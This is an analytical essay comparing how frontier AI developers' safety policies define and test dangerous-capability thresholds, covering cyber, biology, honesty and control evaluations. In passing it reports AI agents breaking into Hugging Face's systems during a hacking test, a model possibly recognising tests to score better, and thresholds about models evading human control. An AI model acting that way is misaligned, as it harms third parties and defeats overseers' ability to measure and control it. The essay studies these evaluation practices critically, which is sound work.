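On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. This was the first time OpenAI had said a model might have reached a Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributed this judgement to internal evaluations from the previous few days and to expert assessments. It quoted the policy's two conditions but gave no scores, cut-offs or indication of which condition Astra might meet.

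"Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard and probably the right one for a danger of this size, but it is hard to tell where it fits in the policy. The Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, and the promise to halt development applies to models at Critical. A separate passage requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. OpenAI did something in between, pausing work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, letting the rest continue, and starting to monitor every use of Astra as an agent.

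If failing to rule out Critical counts as reaching it, OpenAI had to halt development until it had specified Critical safeguards. OpenAI could argue that the stricter requirements were those safeguards, and that it therefore had to stop only work that did not meet them. If "cannot rule out" was a forecast, the duty to halt did not apply. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown, which fits either reading.

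A separate incident makes it harder to tell what the threshold itself changed. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI agents other than Astra had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterwards, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the slowdown might be the first public case of a leading developer delaying a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cited both the incident and the evidence about Astra. The determination of 7 August did lead OpenAI to extend its monitoring to all work in which Astra used tools and to apply its strictest security rules to the model. A significant number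 of Astra workloads were still on hold.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI explained the threshold in slightly weaker language than the original. "Many hardened real-world critical systems" became "many well-protected systems", and "without human intervention" became "without a person guiding each step".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which followed two days later, contains the fullest account of the evidence. In the most persuasive tests, OpenAI's security experts had Astra attack widely used software. They could supervise for safety and check results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, web access, standard research tools and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work.

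After 29 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that ran code outside the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then discovered that this build of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. Astra needed less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of a hardened operating system by attacking its kernel.

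Those two results cover two systems, and it is unclear whether that counts as "many". OpenAI does not say how many targets the experts tried, or how many runs they made at each. Astra also broke into 10 of 22 targets in an internal test on software like that in OpenAI's own systems, almost always through unknown flaws. Including those brings the count to twelve, but OpenAI says it does not depend on this software for its security, so a strict tester might not call the targets critical or hardened. Irregular, an outside security company, reported successful attacks through zero-days on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases.

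Irregular's results also show how much the threshold depends on the meaning of "hardened". Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's experts saw Astra defeat an official browser release and an operating system that they considered hardened. The two teams may have used different targets, different amounts of computing, or different definitions of "hardened". If the policy used Irregular's standard, Irregular's results alone would place Astra below the threshold.

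The browser experiment is a borderline case for "without human intervention", even though that condition seems the easiest of the three to test. A person noticed that the first target was too weak and gave Astra a new instruction. A lenient tester would count this as a second task, which Astra did alone, while a strict one would say that Astra had treated the work as finished and a person had to intervene.

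OpenAI's verdict is still the more reasonable one. Browsers and operating systems are widely used and heavily defended, and a model that can break both within two days of work can probably break many other things. But the experts reached this conclusion by extrapolating from a few striking successes. The text of the system card gives cut-offs for biology but none for Critical cyber ability. The automated cyber tests are mostly supporting evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, although OpenAI warned that the model might have seen the answers in training. On one task, it couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it used another that it recalled. OpenAI then built a newer test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and while taking it the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

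By the time OpenAI announced the designation, much of the slowdown was over. On 28 August it had restarted the large training run it had been holding back for future versions of Astra. It released the model on 3 September, after its leadership, informed by a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, found the safeguards sufficient. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some legitimate defensive work. A Critical designation therefore has real drawbacks for a company, which give it some reason to interpret the policy's vague wording leniently.

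In its 2025 policy, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August it again promised to develop the framework further, and two weeks later it designated Astra under the old conditions. The detailed safeguards in the policy's appendix are for High models. OpenAI reported in its posts that it had strengthened its isolation, monitoring and training, but readers cannot compare the result with a Critical standard in the policy. Stein-Perlman had complained in 2025 that the sections on safeguards said almost nothing about how much assurance the safeguards had to provide. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs and said the company was working on a framework to codify them.

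### Google's critical and tracked levels

Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and works out the smallest set of abilities the model would need. Version 3.1 of the policy added tracked capability levels, which are lower and concern harm that is significant but not severe. If a model reaches a critical level, Google must write a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. If a model reaches only a tracked level, Google assesses the remaining risk without a safety case. If a model reaches neither, Google deems its risk acceptable without further safeguards under the policy.

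A model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help in "reference scenarios" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google does not publish the scenarios in the policy or put a number on "severe".

Even if severe harm were defined by a number, the phrase could mean two things. Suppose severe harm starts at 1,000 deaths, and a model raises the yearly chance of an attack killing 100,000 people from 1% to 1.5%, which adds 500 expected deaths a year. The model is below the level if the added expected harm must itself be severe, but above it if making severe attacks more likely is enough. A tester could easily pick one reading without noticing the other.

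The critical level for cyberattack is worded similarly and requires "sufficient uplift" to cause that harm. This definition is nearly circular, since it doesn't say how much help is sufficient. Google explicitly describes its level for harmful manipulation, a danger missing from OpenAI's list, as exploratory.

A model reaches the first of Google's two critical levels for AI research if Google has used it to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up "substantially" from historical rates. Because the definition is in the past tense, the acceleration must already have happened, whereas Anthropic can count an acceleration it expects. Google also gives no multiple. If AI tripled the pace of progress, a company would meet the numerical part of Anthropic's threshold, which is a doubling, but not the fivefold pace in OpenAI's lagging indicator. Google's wording leaves it unclear whether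 a tripling would count.

The second critical level for AI research is more concrete. A model reaches it if it can fully automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" working to improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google could test this by giving a model a team's work for a few months. It would first have to decide whether "any team" means every team or at least one, because some teams have much more routine work than others.

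Google comes closest to a decision rule in its tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns a model's ability to understand its circumstances and get around basic oversight. A model reaches this level when its abilities mean that, without extra safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". A model can therefore reach the level without being shown to be dangerous. OpenAI ended up applying a similar standard to Astra, but Google wrote its standard into the definition. Google does not say what evidence would be enough to rule the danger out.

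### An alert that Google can move

Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations to find out how close a model is to a tracked or critical level. These test for the specific scenarios it worries about. For critical levels only, the policy also defines an alert threshold, which is meant to warn Google, while a model is still below the critical level, that the model may reach it before the next full assessment.

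Google's alert thresholds are a good idea, and in one respect better than OpenAI's indicative threshold, which signals that a model may already have crossed the capability threshold. But Google publishes no values for them in the policy. It says they may draw on test results, expert opinion and other information, so some may not be numbers.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on stronger safeguards. But if Google judges that the risks are still acceptable and the model still "distant" from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold "to ensure the safety buffer remains appropriate".

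The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. An alert threshold that behaves as Google describes would satisfy something like this:

alert threshold = critical level − expected progress before the next assessment − allowance for error

Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of 80 on some test. Google expects 12 points of progress before it next assesses its models and allows 3 points for error, so it sets the alert 15 points lower, at 65. A model then scores 68, and Google's experts find that the test is easier than the real task and that a dangerous model would score about 95. The alert should move up to 80, which keeps the 15-point buffer. If the critical level had stayed at 80 but expected progress had doubled to 24 points, the alert should have moved down to 53. Google's policy also covers this case, allowing it to adjust alert thresholds or test more often if the pace of progress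 makes the buffer inadequate.

Google also says it sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than critical levels. If a model can trigger the alert while still far from the critical level, the threshold was set too early, and leaving it there would produce more false alarms.

An unjustified change would look the same from outside. If Google moved the alert from 65 to 80 because a product was due, while the critical level was still at 80, the buffer would be zero and the next warning would come too late. Whether or not the change was justified, Google could then truthfully report that the model had not reached the alert threshold. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to see the old value, the new value and the evidence that the critical level was further off than Google had thought. Google does not promise to publish any of these. It also makes the change after seeing the score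 that set off the alert, when it would be most tempted to explain the score away.

Google also sets no interval between assessments, in either months or computing power. It conducts a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and reassesses later versions if they are materially more capable in a way that could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The expected progress in the formula therefore depends on a release schedule that is not in the policy, so even someone who knew the alert threshold could not work out whether the buffer was large enough.

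### Subjective analysis and evidence from inside the company

Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. OpenAI makes a similar admission when it refers to "holistic judgment". Neither policy prevents the company from using that judgement to overrule a high score as well as a low one.

For AI research, Google also counts its own experience of how much AI is speeding up its work as evidence. Google explains that its tests for weapons or cyberattack abilities have to allow for outsiders who will work much harder than its testers to bring out a dangerous ability. It does not expect anyone to work harder than Google at using its models for AI research, so if the models were substantially accelerating progress, the company would see it in its own projects.

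That argument is reasonable, and internal records may well be better evidence than a benchmark of small research tasks. The argument is weaker for a newly trained model, because Google's researchers will not have had time to learn how to use it. Internal records are also the hardest evidence for outsiders to check, as Anthropic's redactions showed.

### Both policies against the checklist

The marks below are based only on the policies, not on the reports about individual models. "Stated" means the policy answers the question an auditor would ask, and "partly stated" means it gives a principle or a partial answer.

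| What a tester needs to know | OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Google, version 3.1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Quantity being estimated | Partly stated: defines novices and a 2021 baseline for High biology, but not "meaningful", "many" or "hardened" | Partly stated: compares misuse with a world without generative AI, but gives no scenarios and no figure for "severe" |
| 2. Task set | Absent: one example of the topics in the biology tests | Absent |
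| 3. Model version and safeguards | Stated: the release candidate, in a version that almost never refuses | Partly stated: explains which versions need an assessment, but not whether refusals are off |
| 4. Elicitation | Partly stated: the high end of what attackers could do, with no budget | Partly stated: "appropriate" scaffolding and computing power |
| 5. Attempts per task | Absent | Absent |
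| 6. Aggregation rule | Absent | Absent |
| 7. Treatment of uncertainty | Partly stated: treats results as a lower bound, with no method for adjusting them | Partly stated: calls for conservative evaluations, with no method |
| 8. Cut-off and safety buffer | Partly stated: sets indicative thresholds in advance, with no values and no buffer | Partly stated: explains alert thresholds and the buffer, with no values |
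| 9. Decision rule | Partly stated: the advisory group may find a model below a threshold if no test reached its cut-off | Partly stated: an alert leads to a closer assessment, and doubt counts against the model at one tracked level |
| 10. Who decides and who may change the rules | Partly stated: names who decides and who changes the policy, but not who may change a cut-off | Partly stated: leaves decisions to an unnamed "governance function" and allows changes to alert thresholds |

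## Policies that name a number, and whether others should

OpenAI and Google keep their cut-offs out of their policies, but a few developers have published theirs. When METR compared twelve policies in December 2025, it singled out two that relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks. One came from xAI, which makes the Grok models, and the other from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. xAI has since deleted its numbers. Meta added numbers to its policy in April 2026 for cyberattack, biology and loss of control.

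Microsoft and Amazon define their thresholds in words rather than numbers. Microsoft rates a model's dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical, and said in an earlier version of its policy that it used qualitative thresholds for their flexibility. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft again stresses flexibility and expects to revise the document significantly as the science advances. METR found capability thresholds of some kind in nine of the twelve policies it reviewed. NVIDIA's policy was one of the three without any, and METR's list included no Chinese company.

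### xAI's two limits

In August, xAI (2025) announced "quantitative thresholds" for its models, and the policy version it issued on 30 December (xAI, 2025) contained two. xAI would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries" about biology and chemistry. The policy also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

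For the restricted queries, xAI specified the cut-off and the topic, and said the questions came from an internal set it developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. It did not give the number of questions or attempts. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, pointed out that xAI also did not say whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals.

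An average over many questions can also hide a serious gap. Suppose the set has 1,000 questions, 40 of them about growing one virus. A model that answers all 40 and refuses the other 960 has an answer rate of 4% and passes, though someone who wanted to grow that virus would get an answer to every one of those 40 questions.

The choice of questions matters as much as the cut-off. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports two results that would fall on opposite sides of the old limit. Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous query in one biology suite, an answer rate of 0%. In another suite, whose queries were not malicious but could help with biological weapons, it refused 90.7% of the most severe ones, an answer rate of about 9%. xAI could reasonably have argued that only the 0% counted, because the old limit was a condition for deployment and the company generally ran its biology tests without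 production safeguards. But a tester would have had to infer this from the phrase "system deployment".

The limit also applied only to questions about biology and chemistry. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published while the limit was in force, reported that the model complied with at most 2% of harmful requests in chat, even under attack, but with 30% on AgentHarm, a test in which the model acts as an agent. The AgentHarm result did not count against the limit.

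In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) want developers to require that once a model's abilities reach a stated level, its safeguards reach a stated level too. xAI set a level only for safeguards, which has the advantage that the limit can be applied without first deciding how capable the model is. But the same 4% leak is trivial from a model that knows little virology and worrying from one that could coach someone through an experiment. The limit made sense for misuse through xAI's own products, but it had no bearing on what a thief could do with a stolen model after removing its safeguards.

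The MASK limit was less closely tied to the harm it was meant to prevent. xAI used it for loss of control, reasoning that a tendency to deceive might make such scenarios more likely. Even if that is true, a model that lies under pressure 49% of the time would pass. The benchmark also provides little evidence about whether a model could evade its developer if it tried.

Naming a benchmark doesn't fully define the measurement, either. The Grok 4.6 card reports a dishonesty rate of 1.9% on "MASK-Rectified", for which xAI changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying. The change is defensible, because playing a role isn't lying, but it can only lower the rate. A reader who knew the old limit could not tell from the card how the model would have scored under the old grading.

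By then xAI had removed the limit. The policy that took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026) states no numerical limit and names no benchmark, although xAI had said six months earlier that it planned to add more thresholds. The policy refers to risk tiers without setting them out, and says the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

The Grok 4.6 card states that the model "scores below the FAIF safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge", but the FAIF, xAI's June policy, contains no such thresholds. xAI may have them in an internal document.

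### Magic's trigger for testing

Magic's 2024 AGI Readiness Policy used a number to decide when to start testing for dangerous abilities, rather than to judge whether a model was dangerous. If a model passed 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems, Magic would have to begin those tests, and halt development if they were not ready.

This is a reasonable use for a crude number, because a coding benchmark takes little work to run and a false alarm only leads to some extra evaluation. Magic left most of the later steps open. According to METR, Magic described its dangerous capability levels as high-level and illustrative, and promised to develop detailed evaluations with experts before deploying frontier coding models. The 50% threshold also needs to specify which problems to use, because LiveCodeBench keeps growing and testers who use problems from different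 months can get different scores from the same model.

Of the four dangers Magic listed, programming skill is somewhat relevant to cyberattack and automated AI research, but much less relevant to biological weapons. A model could be good at virology but mediocre at programming, and so not set off the trigger. That may be an acceptable risk for a company that builds only coding models, but a developer of general models should not copy the trigger.

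xAI and Magic also had an omission in common. METR found commitments to elicitation in seven of the twelve policies, and neither of theirs was among them. The two companies most willing to name a score had therefore said the least about how hard testers must try to obtain it.

### Meta's numbers

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, has the most complete numerical rule in any of these policies, which covers cyberattacks. Testers give the model simple "capture the flag" challenges, which require it to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text. If the model scores below 75% pass@10 in every category of challenge, Meta concludes that its risk is "moderate or lower". If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high", does not deploy it in that setting and moves on to harder tests. A single success in those tests can confirm the rating,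 for example if the model completes one attack on a realistic corporate network in ten attempts without setting off an alarm.

Meta thus states the number of attempts, the aggregation rule, the cut-off and what happens above and below it. The rule is also cautious, because even a model that is fairly unreliable at hacking gets a closer look. A model with a 13% chance of solving each challenge on any one attempt will solve about 75% of the challenges at least once in ten attempts.

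The main gap is that Meta does not specify the size of the task set. It mentions Cybench, a public benchmark, as a possible source of simple challenges. Cybench has 40 challenges in six categories, or fewer than seven per category on average. In a category of seven, solving six challenges instead of five raises a model's score from 71% to 86%, which is enough to cross the threshold. Meta gives no rule for handling the uncertainty in scores based on so few challenges. Its summary of the procedure also contains a drafting error, stating that a model proceeds to the harder tests if it scores "below" the threshold. This is the opposite of what Meta writes elsewhere, though the intended meaning is clear.

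Meta's other numbers are limits on behaviour. They appear here beside the headline results from two Meta reports, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April) and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026).

| Test | Limit in Meta's policy | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER (refusing dangerous biology questions) | At least 80% refusals or safe answers | 98.0% | 97.7% |
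| BioTIER under attack | At least 40% "against all adversarial attacks" in a typical set | Not in the headline results | Not in the headline results |
| MASK (honesty under pressure) | At least 40% | 89.1% | 95.7% |
| Agentic Misalignment (harmful acts in pursuit of a goal) | At most 50% | 47.7% | 1.1% |

Meta calls these limits illustrative and says that those on MASK and Agentic Misalignment apply only once a model reaches certain abilities, so it is hard to tell how firmly Meta has committed to them. The second BioTIER limit can be read in two ways. Suppose testers try three attacks, and the model still refuses 60% of questions under each. If the 40% minimum applies to each attack separately, the model passes. If a question counts only when the model refuses it under all three attacks, and the attacks succeed independently, the score is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, and the model fails.

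Whether a model passes a limit on MASK can depend on which developer set the limit. In April, Meta recorded 44.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If that figure is the share of answers that aren't lies, Gemini's dishonesty rate was about 56%, which would pass Meta's limit but fail xAI's old one. In July, Meta recorded 40.5% for a model with the same name, which on the same reading would still pass Meta's limit by half a point.

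The contrast is sharper in biology. Muse Spark scored 49.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, and 88.4% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Based on these and other tests, Meta decided that it could not rule out a substantial contribution to an attack, and rated the model "high" before safeguards. Grok 4.6 scored higher on both, with 67.4% and 90.0%, but xAI placed it below its thresholds. The companies may have run the tests differently. They also considered different users, as xAI referred to limited help for "an already-trained actor", whereas Meta's scenarios include people with low or moderate skill. Neither company's policy sets a cut-off for either test, so nobody can tell from the policies which verdict was wrong.

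Meta's policy also contains a rare attempt to define accelerating AI progress, where Google's policy uses only the word "substantially". Meta would look for models that saturate new benchmarks in several fields within six months of release, and that do so for at least two of the latest benchmarks in each field within 18 months. Testers could apply this once they agreed on what "saturate" means. But the result depends partly on how difficult the benchmarks are, so a run of easy ones could look like an acceleration.

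When Meta added more numbers to its policy, it also made the policy stricter in some ways and looser in others. According to the change log, a model now gets a high-risk or critical rating if it would "substantially contribute" to an attack, rather than "uniquely enable" one, which should catch more models. Meta also changed the response to a critical rating from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

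### What the ratings reward

Outside groups have compared the policies, but mostly on criteria other than precision. METR's comparison records whether each policy contains nine elements, such as capability thresholds or accountability, and quotes the relevant passages, so a policy with a vague threshold gets the same mark as one with an exact threshold.

Stelling and colleagues, writing for the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

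Measurement falls mostly under "risk analysis and evaluation", one of the study's four dimensions. A policy combining all the companies' best practices would score only 39% on that dimension, compared with 75% on governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk may still be in development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The study checks whether commitments appear in companies' written policies, and does not assess how good those commitments are or whether companies followed them.

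The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on a broader range of conduct, with risk assessment as one of six domains. Anthropic again came first overall. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it had a broader set of evaluations and a wider range of external testers. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed.

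A company can do well in these ratings without a testable threshold. Anthropic led both, although it has removed most of the numbers from its policy. The raters' approach is reasonable, since a company with an accountable risk officer and good outside testing may well be safer than one with a precise but irrelevant cut-off. But a company's grade is little help in deciding whether a particular model crossed a threshold.

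### Does a fixed number do what its supporters hope?

Supporters of fixed numbers hope to stop developers from moving a cut-off after seeing the score, but xAI's experience suggests that a number alone is not enough. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* describes how xAI handled the MASK result of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. The company said the result posed no serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. xAI's policy had no exception for intended use. The fixed number did make the departure obvious, which the critic could not have shown if xAI had promised only to keep dishonesty "acceptably low".

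A developer also has to set its number before it sees the result, and publication dates often can't establish that it did. Meta published its 50% limit on Agentic Misalignment on 7 April and its report on Muse Spark, which scored 47.7%, on 28 April. Meta may well have settled on 50% long before it tested the model, but the dates don't rule out that it chose the limit after seeing the score. With a margin of 2.3 points, it is reasonable to ask which came first.

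Outsiders can also check a reported number if the test is public, as Meta did when it ran MASK on its competitors' models. They could not check xAI's answer rate because the questions were private, and the same critic noted that xAI did not say whether it had met the limit. When a test is private, outsiders can check whether the company kept to its published cut-off only if they trust the reported score or an auditor can see the test.

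The most common objection to naming a number is that tests saturate, which happens fast. Muse Spark scored 65.4% on Cybench at one attempt per challenge in April, and its successor scored 92.9% in July. On the cyber questions in WMDP, models from four companies scored between 89.8% and 90.5%, so almost any cut-off would put them all on the same side. How much harm this does depends on what the number is for. Under Meta's 75% rule, every new model then goes on to the harder tests, which costs money but lets no model skip them. Saturation is more dangerous when models must exceed a limit to count as safe, because every model passes and the result looks reassuring. Developers therefore have reason to use numbers to rule out danger early, and to replace them when they stop separating models.

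Fixed tests can also miss new dangers. Meta gives a similar reason for having no fixed set of evaluations, and it added loss of control to its policy only in the second version. But a developer that commits to certain tests can still run others, so the objection applies only to a rule that treats the listed tests as sufficient. Flexibility has not solved the problem either. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies, including companies whose thresholds are stated entirely in words, scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

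The objection about training towards the target seems to me the strongest, though it applies unevenly. Developers have good reason to raise their models' scores on honesty and refusals, but a higher score is useful only if the model really becomes more honest, rather than just learning to recognise the test. Muse Spark's rate on Agentic Misalignment fell from 47.7% to 1.1% in one release, and the figures alone are not enough to tell whether the model improved in this way or learned to recognise the test. There was some reason for concern, because Apollo Research, an outside tester, had found that the earlier model showed the highest rate of test awareness it had seen. Meta's follow-up found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or launch decisions, and most of the affected tests had publicly available materials.

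Developers have an incentive to score low on tests of dangerous ability, and they can do so simply by not trying hard to draw out what the model can do. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this. Meta withholds some of the tests behind its thresholds from the teams that train its models, which helps prevent training to the tests, but preventing weak testing requires a stated standard for how testers should draw out the model's abilities.

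These arguments are strong against a number that stays in a policy for years, but much weaker against one that a developer sets for a single round of tests.

### A plan registered before the test

A developer could write a dated evaluation plan for each major model, register it before testing begins, and explain every departure from it when publishing the results. The policy would still describe the danger and require the developer to register a plan, but the details that change, such as the tasks, the number of attempts, the cut-off and the decision rule, would go in the plan.

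Clinical trials work much like this. Researchers name the main outcome in a public registry before they enrol patients. Statisticians then finalise an analysis plan before anyone learns which patients received the drug, and they record both dates. They can still change the plan or explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell planned analyses from later ones.

AI developers have no equivalent of unblinding a clinical trial. They run benchmarks throughout training, so a company could look at an early version's scores and then register a cut-off it could easily meet. The plan would therefore have to list any results the company had already seen. It would be better to also reserve a set of tasks that nobody runs until the plan is registered.

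Another difference is that an AI developer usually wants to show that a dangerous ability is absent, which careless work makes easier. In most drug trials, the sponsor has to show an effect, and careless work gets in the way. The closer comparison is a trial meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, where sloppy conduct can hide a real difference. Good trials of that kind need evidence that they could have detected such a difference. An evaluation plan could require the same by including a model already known to have the dangerous ability or a weaker, related ability. If the testers can't bring out the ability in that model, their failure to find it in the new one is very weak evidence that it is absent.

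The plan should set a minimum for elicitation but no maximum. Testers who think of a better prompt halfway through should use it and report the score with and without it. If the extra work can only move a model from below the cut-off to above it, the developer gains nothing by calling a lucky prompt a departure from the plan.

A developer that needs to keep its full plan secret can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word, and show the text to an auditor. It can still publish the cut-offs and the number of attempts. The extra work would be modest for companies that already do what they say. OpenAI says it sets indicative thresholds in advance, and Meta promises to describe its elicitation in its reports and to justify changes to its policy in a log.

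Registration would not stop a company from setting a limit so lenient that no model would ever reach it, but the company would at least have to do so publicly, before it knew the score. Someone would also have to compare the registered plan with the report. Medical researchers sometimes publish different outcomes from the ones they registered, and readers may not notice until somebody compares the two documents.

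## Where the cut-offs appear: system cards and risk reports

OpenAI and Anthropic usually disclose what score would have worried them only in a system card, next to the model's result, which makes it hard to tell whether the cut-off or the result came first. OpenAI's four cut-offs for High biology ability are the same in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, and its September card for GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI did not choose them to suit Astra. But OpenAI also introduced three new tests of Critical biology ability in the Astra card, where it published their cut-offs alongside Astra's scores.

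Anthropic published many of its biology cut-offs in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It withheld some cut-offs and results as too sensitive, but shared its full assessment with its outside testers.

### Experts as the yardstick

OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. All four concern laboratory work, because OpenAI suspects that practical know-how is one of the main things novices lack. In three of the tests, the cut-off is roughly the score that only the top fifth of human experts reached. In the fourth, it is the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

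The table covers these four tests, two of OpenAI's cyber tests and two of Anthropic's biology tests. "Not stated" means the text of the card gives no value. The text gives no confidence intervals for these scores. The figures in brackets count Astra's refusals as correct answers.

| Test and model | Tasks | Attempts per task | Score | Human baseline | Cut-off | Company's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
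| Virology troubleshooting, GPT-6 Astra | 322 | Not stated | 55.8% (63.1%) | 36 virologists, averaging 22.1% | 31% | Above |
| ProtocolQA (published lab protocols), GPT-6 Astra | 108 | Not stated | 41.4% (45.4%) | 19 PhD scientists | 54% | Below |
| Tacit knowledge, GPT-6 Astra | 60 | Not stated | 63.3% (90.0%) | Experts' most common answers, 80% | 80% | Above, counting refusals |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished lab protocols), GPT-6 Astra | 156 | Not stated | 48.4% (63.5%) | 12 PhD experts | 36.4% | Above |
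| SRE-Bench (reverse engineering), GPT-6 Astra | 262 | 4 | 99.2% | Not stated | Not stated | Part of the case for Critical |
| Sandbox Bench (breaking into software), GPT-6 Astra | 22 | Not stated | 45.5% | Not stated | Not stated | Part of the case for Critical |
| Bioweapons knowledge, Claude Opus 4 | 33 | Not stated | 17 of 33 | Novices, intermediates and experts | 27 of 33 | Well below |
| Long virology task 1, Claude Opus 4 | Several subtasks | 5, keeping the best | 0.83 | Not stated | Under 0.5 rules out, over 0.8 rules in | More concern |

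Astra's result on the tacit-knowledge test depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. Its score of 63.3% means 38 correct answers out of 60, and OpenAI counted another 16 as correct because the model had refused or had not fully answered. To reach the cut-off of 48, Astra would have needed to get 10 of those 16 right. It would have got about four by guessing among the four options, or about fourteen if it had been as accurate as it was on the 44 questions it did answer. OpenAI's method is suitably cautious, but testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse would have shown directly whether it could reach the cut-off. OpenAI used such a version in its tests for Critical ability.

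Three of the four tests ended above their cut-offs, and OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra as High "precautionarily". Its policy has no rule for a result of three out of four, but the card shows what the company does in practice. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three tests that ended above their cut-offs, the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, because models may have become too good for them to be informative. If it had already dropped them, one test would have been above its cut-off and one below, and OpenAI has not published a rule for that result either.

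The virology questions come from SecureBio, and Anthropic uses them too. Anthropic set its cut-off at 22.1%, the average expert's score, while OpenAI chose 31%. A model that scored 25% would therefore be above Anthropic's cut-off but below OpenAI's. This gap did not affect either company's latest models, which scored far above both figures, but it would have mattered when models were weaker. Anthropic's choice seems better for a threshold about novices, who could surely benefit from an adviser as good as the average virologist. OpenAI does not explain in the card why the adviser has to match the top fifth.

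Anthropic was much less strict with its 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge. A model reached the cut-off only if it matched or beat the experts on at least 27 of them. A typical expert would presumably match or beat other experts on somewhat more than half. A model could therefore know as much as a typical expert and still fall well short of the level that Anthropic took as a sign that novices would become dangerous.

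The cyber tests show rapid progress but have no cut-offs. On SRE-Bench, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges at least once in four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship model. On Sandbox Bench, Astra broke into 10 targets and Sol into one. OpenAI classified Sol as High and Astra as Critical, so any SRE-Bench cut-off between about 69% and 99% would be consistent with both classifications.

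### The Claude Opus 4 uplift trial

An uplift trial is a more direct measure than test questions of how much a model would help somebody. Researchers give one group of people the model and compare their work with that of a control group. Anthropic ran one for Claude Opus 4, and the system card gives enough detail to follow the company's reasoning from the trial's design to its conclusion.

Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards, along with its tools for longer reasoning and research, but nobody told them how best to use it. Anthropic recruited the participants from outside the company, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the key steps.

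The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic divided each assisted group's score by the control group's and reported an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

It had two cut-offs for comparison. An uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable. An uplift of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk.

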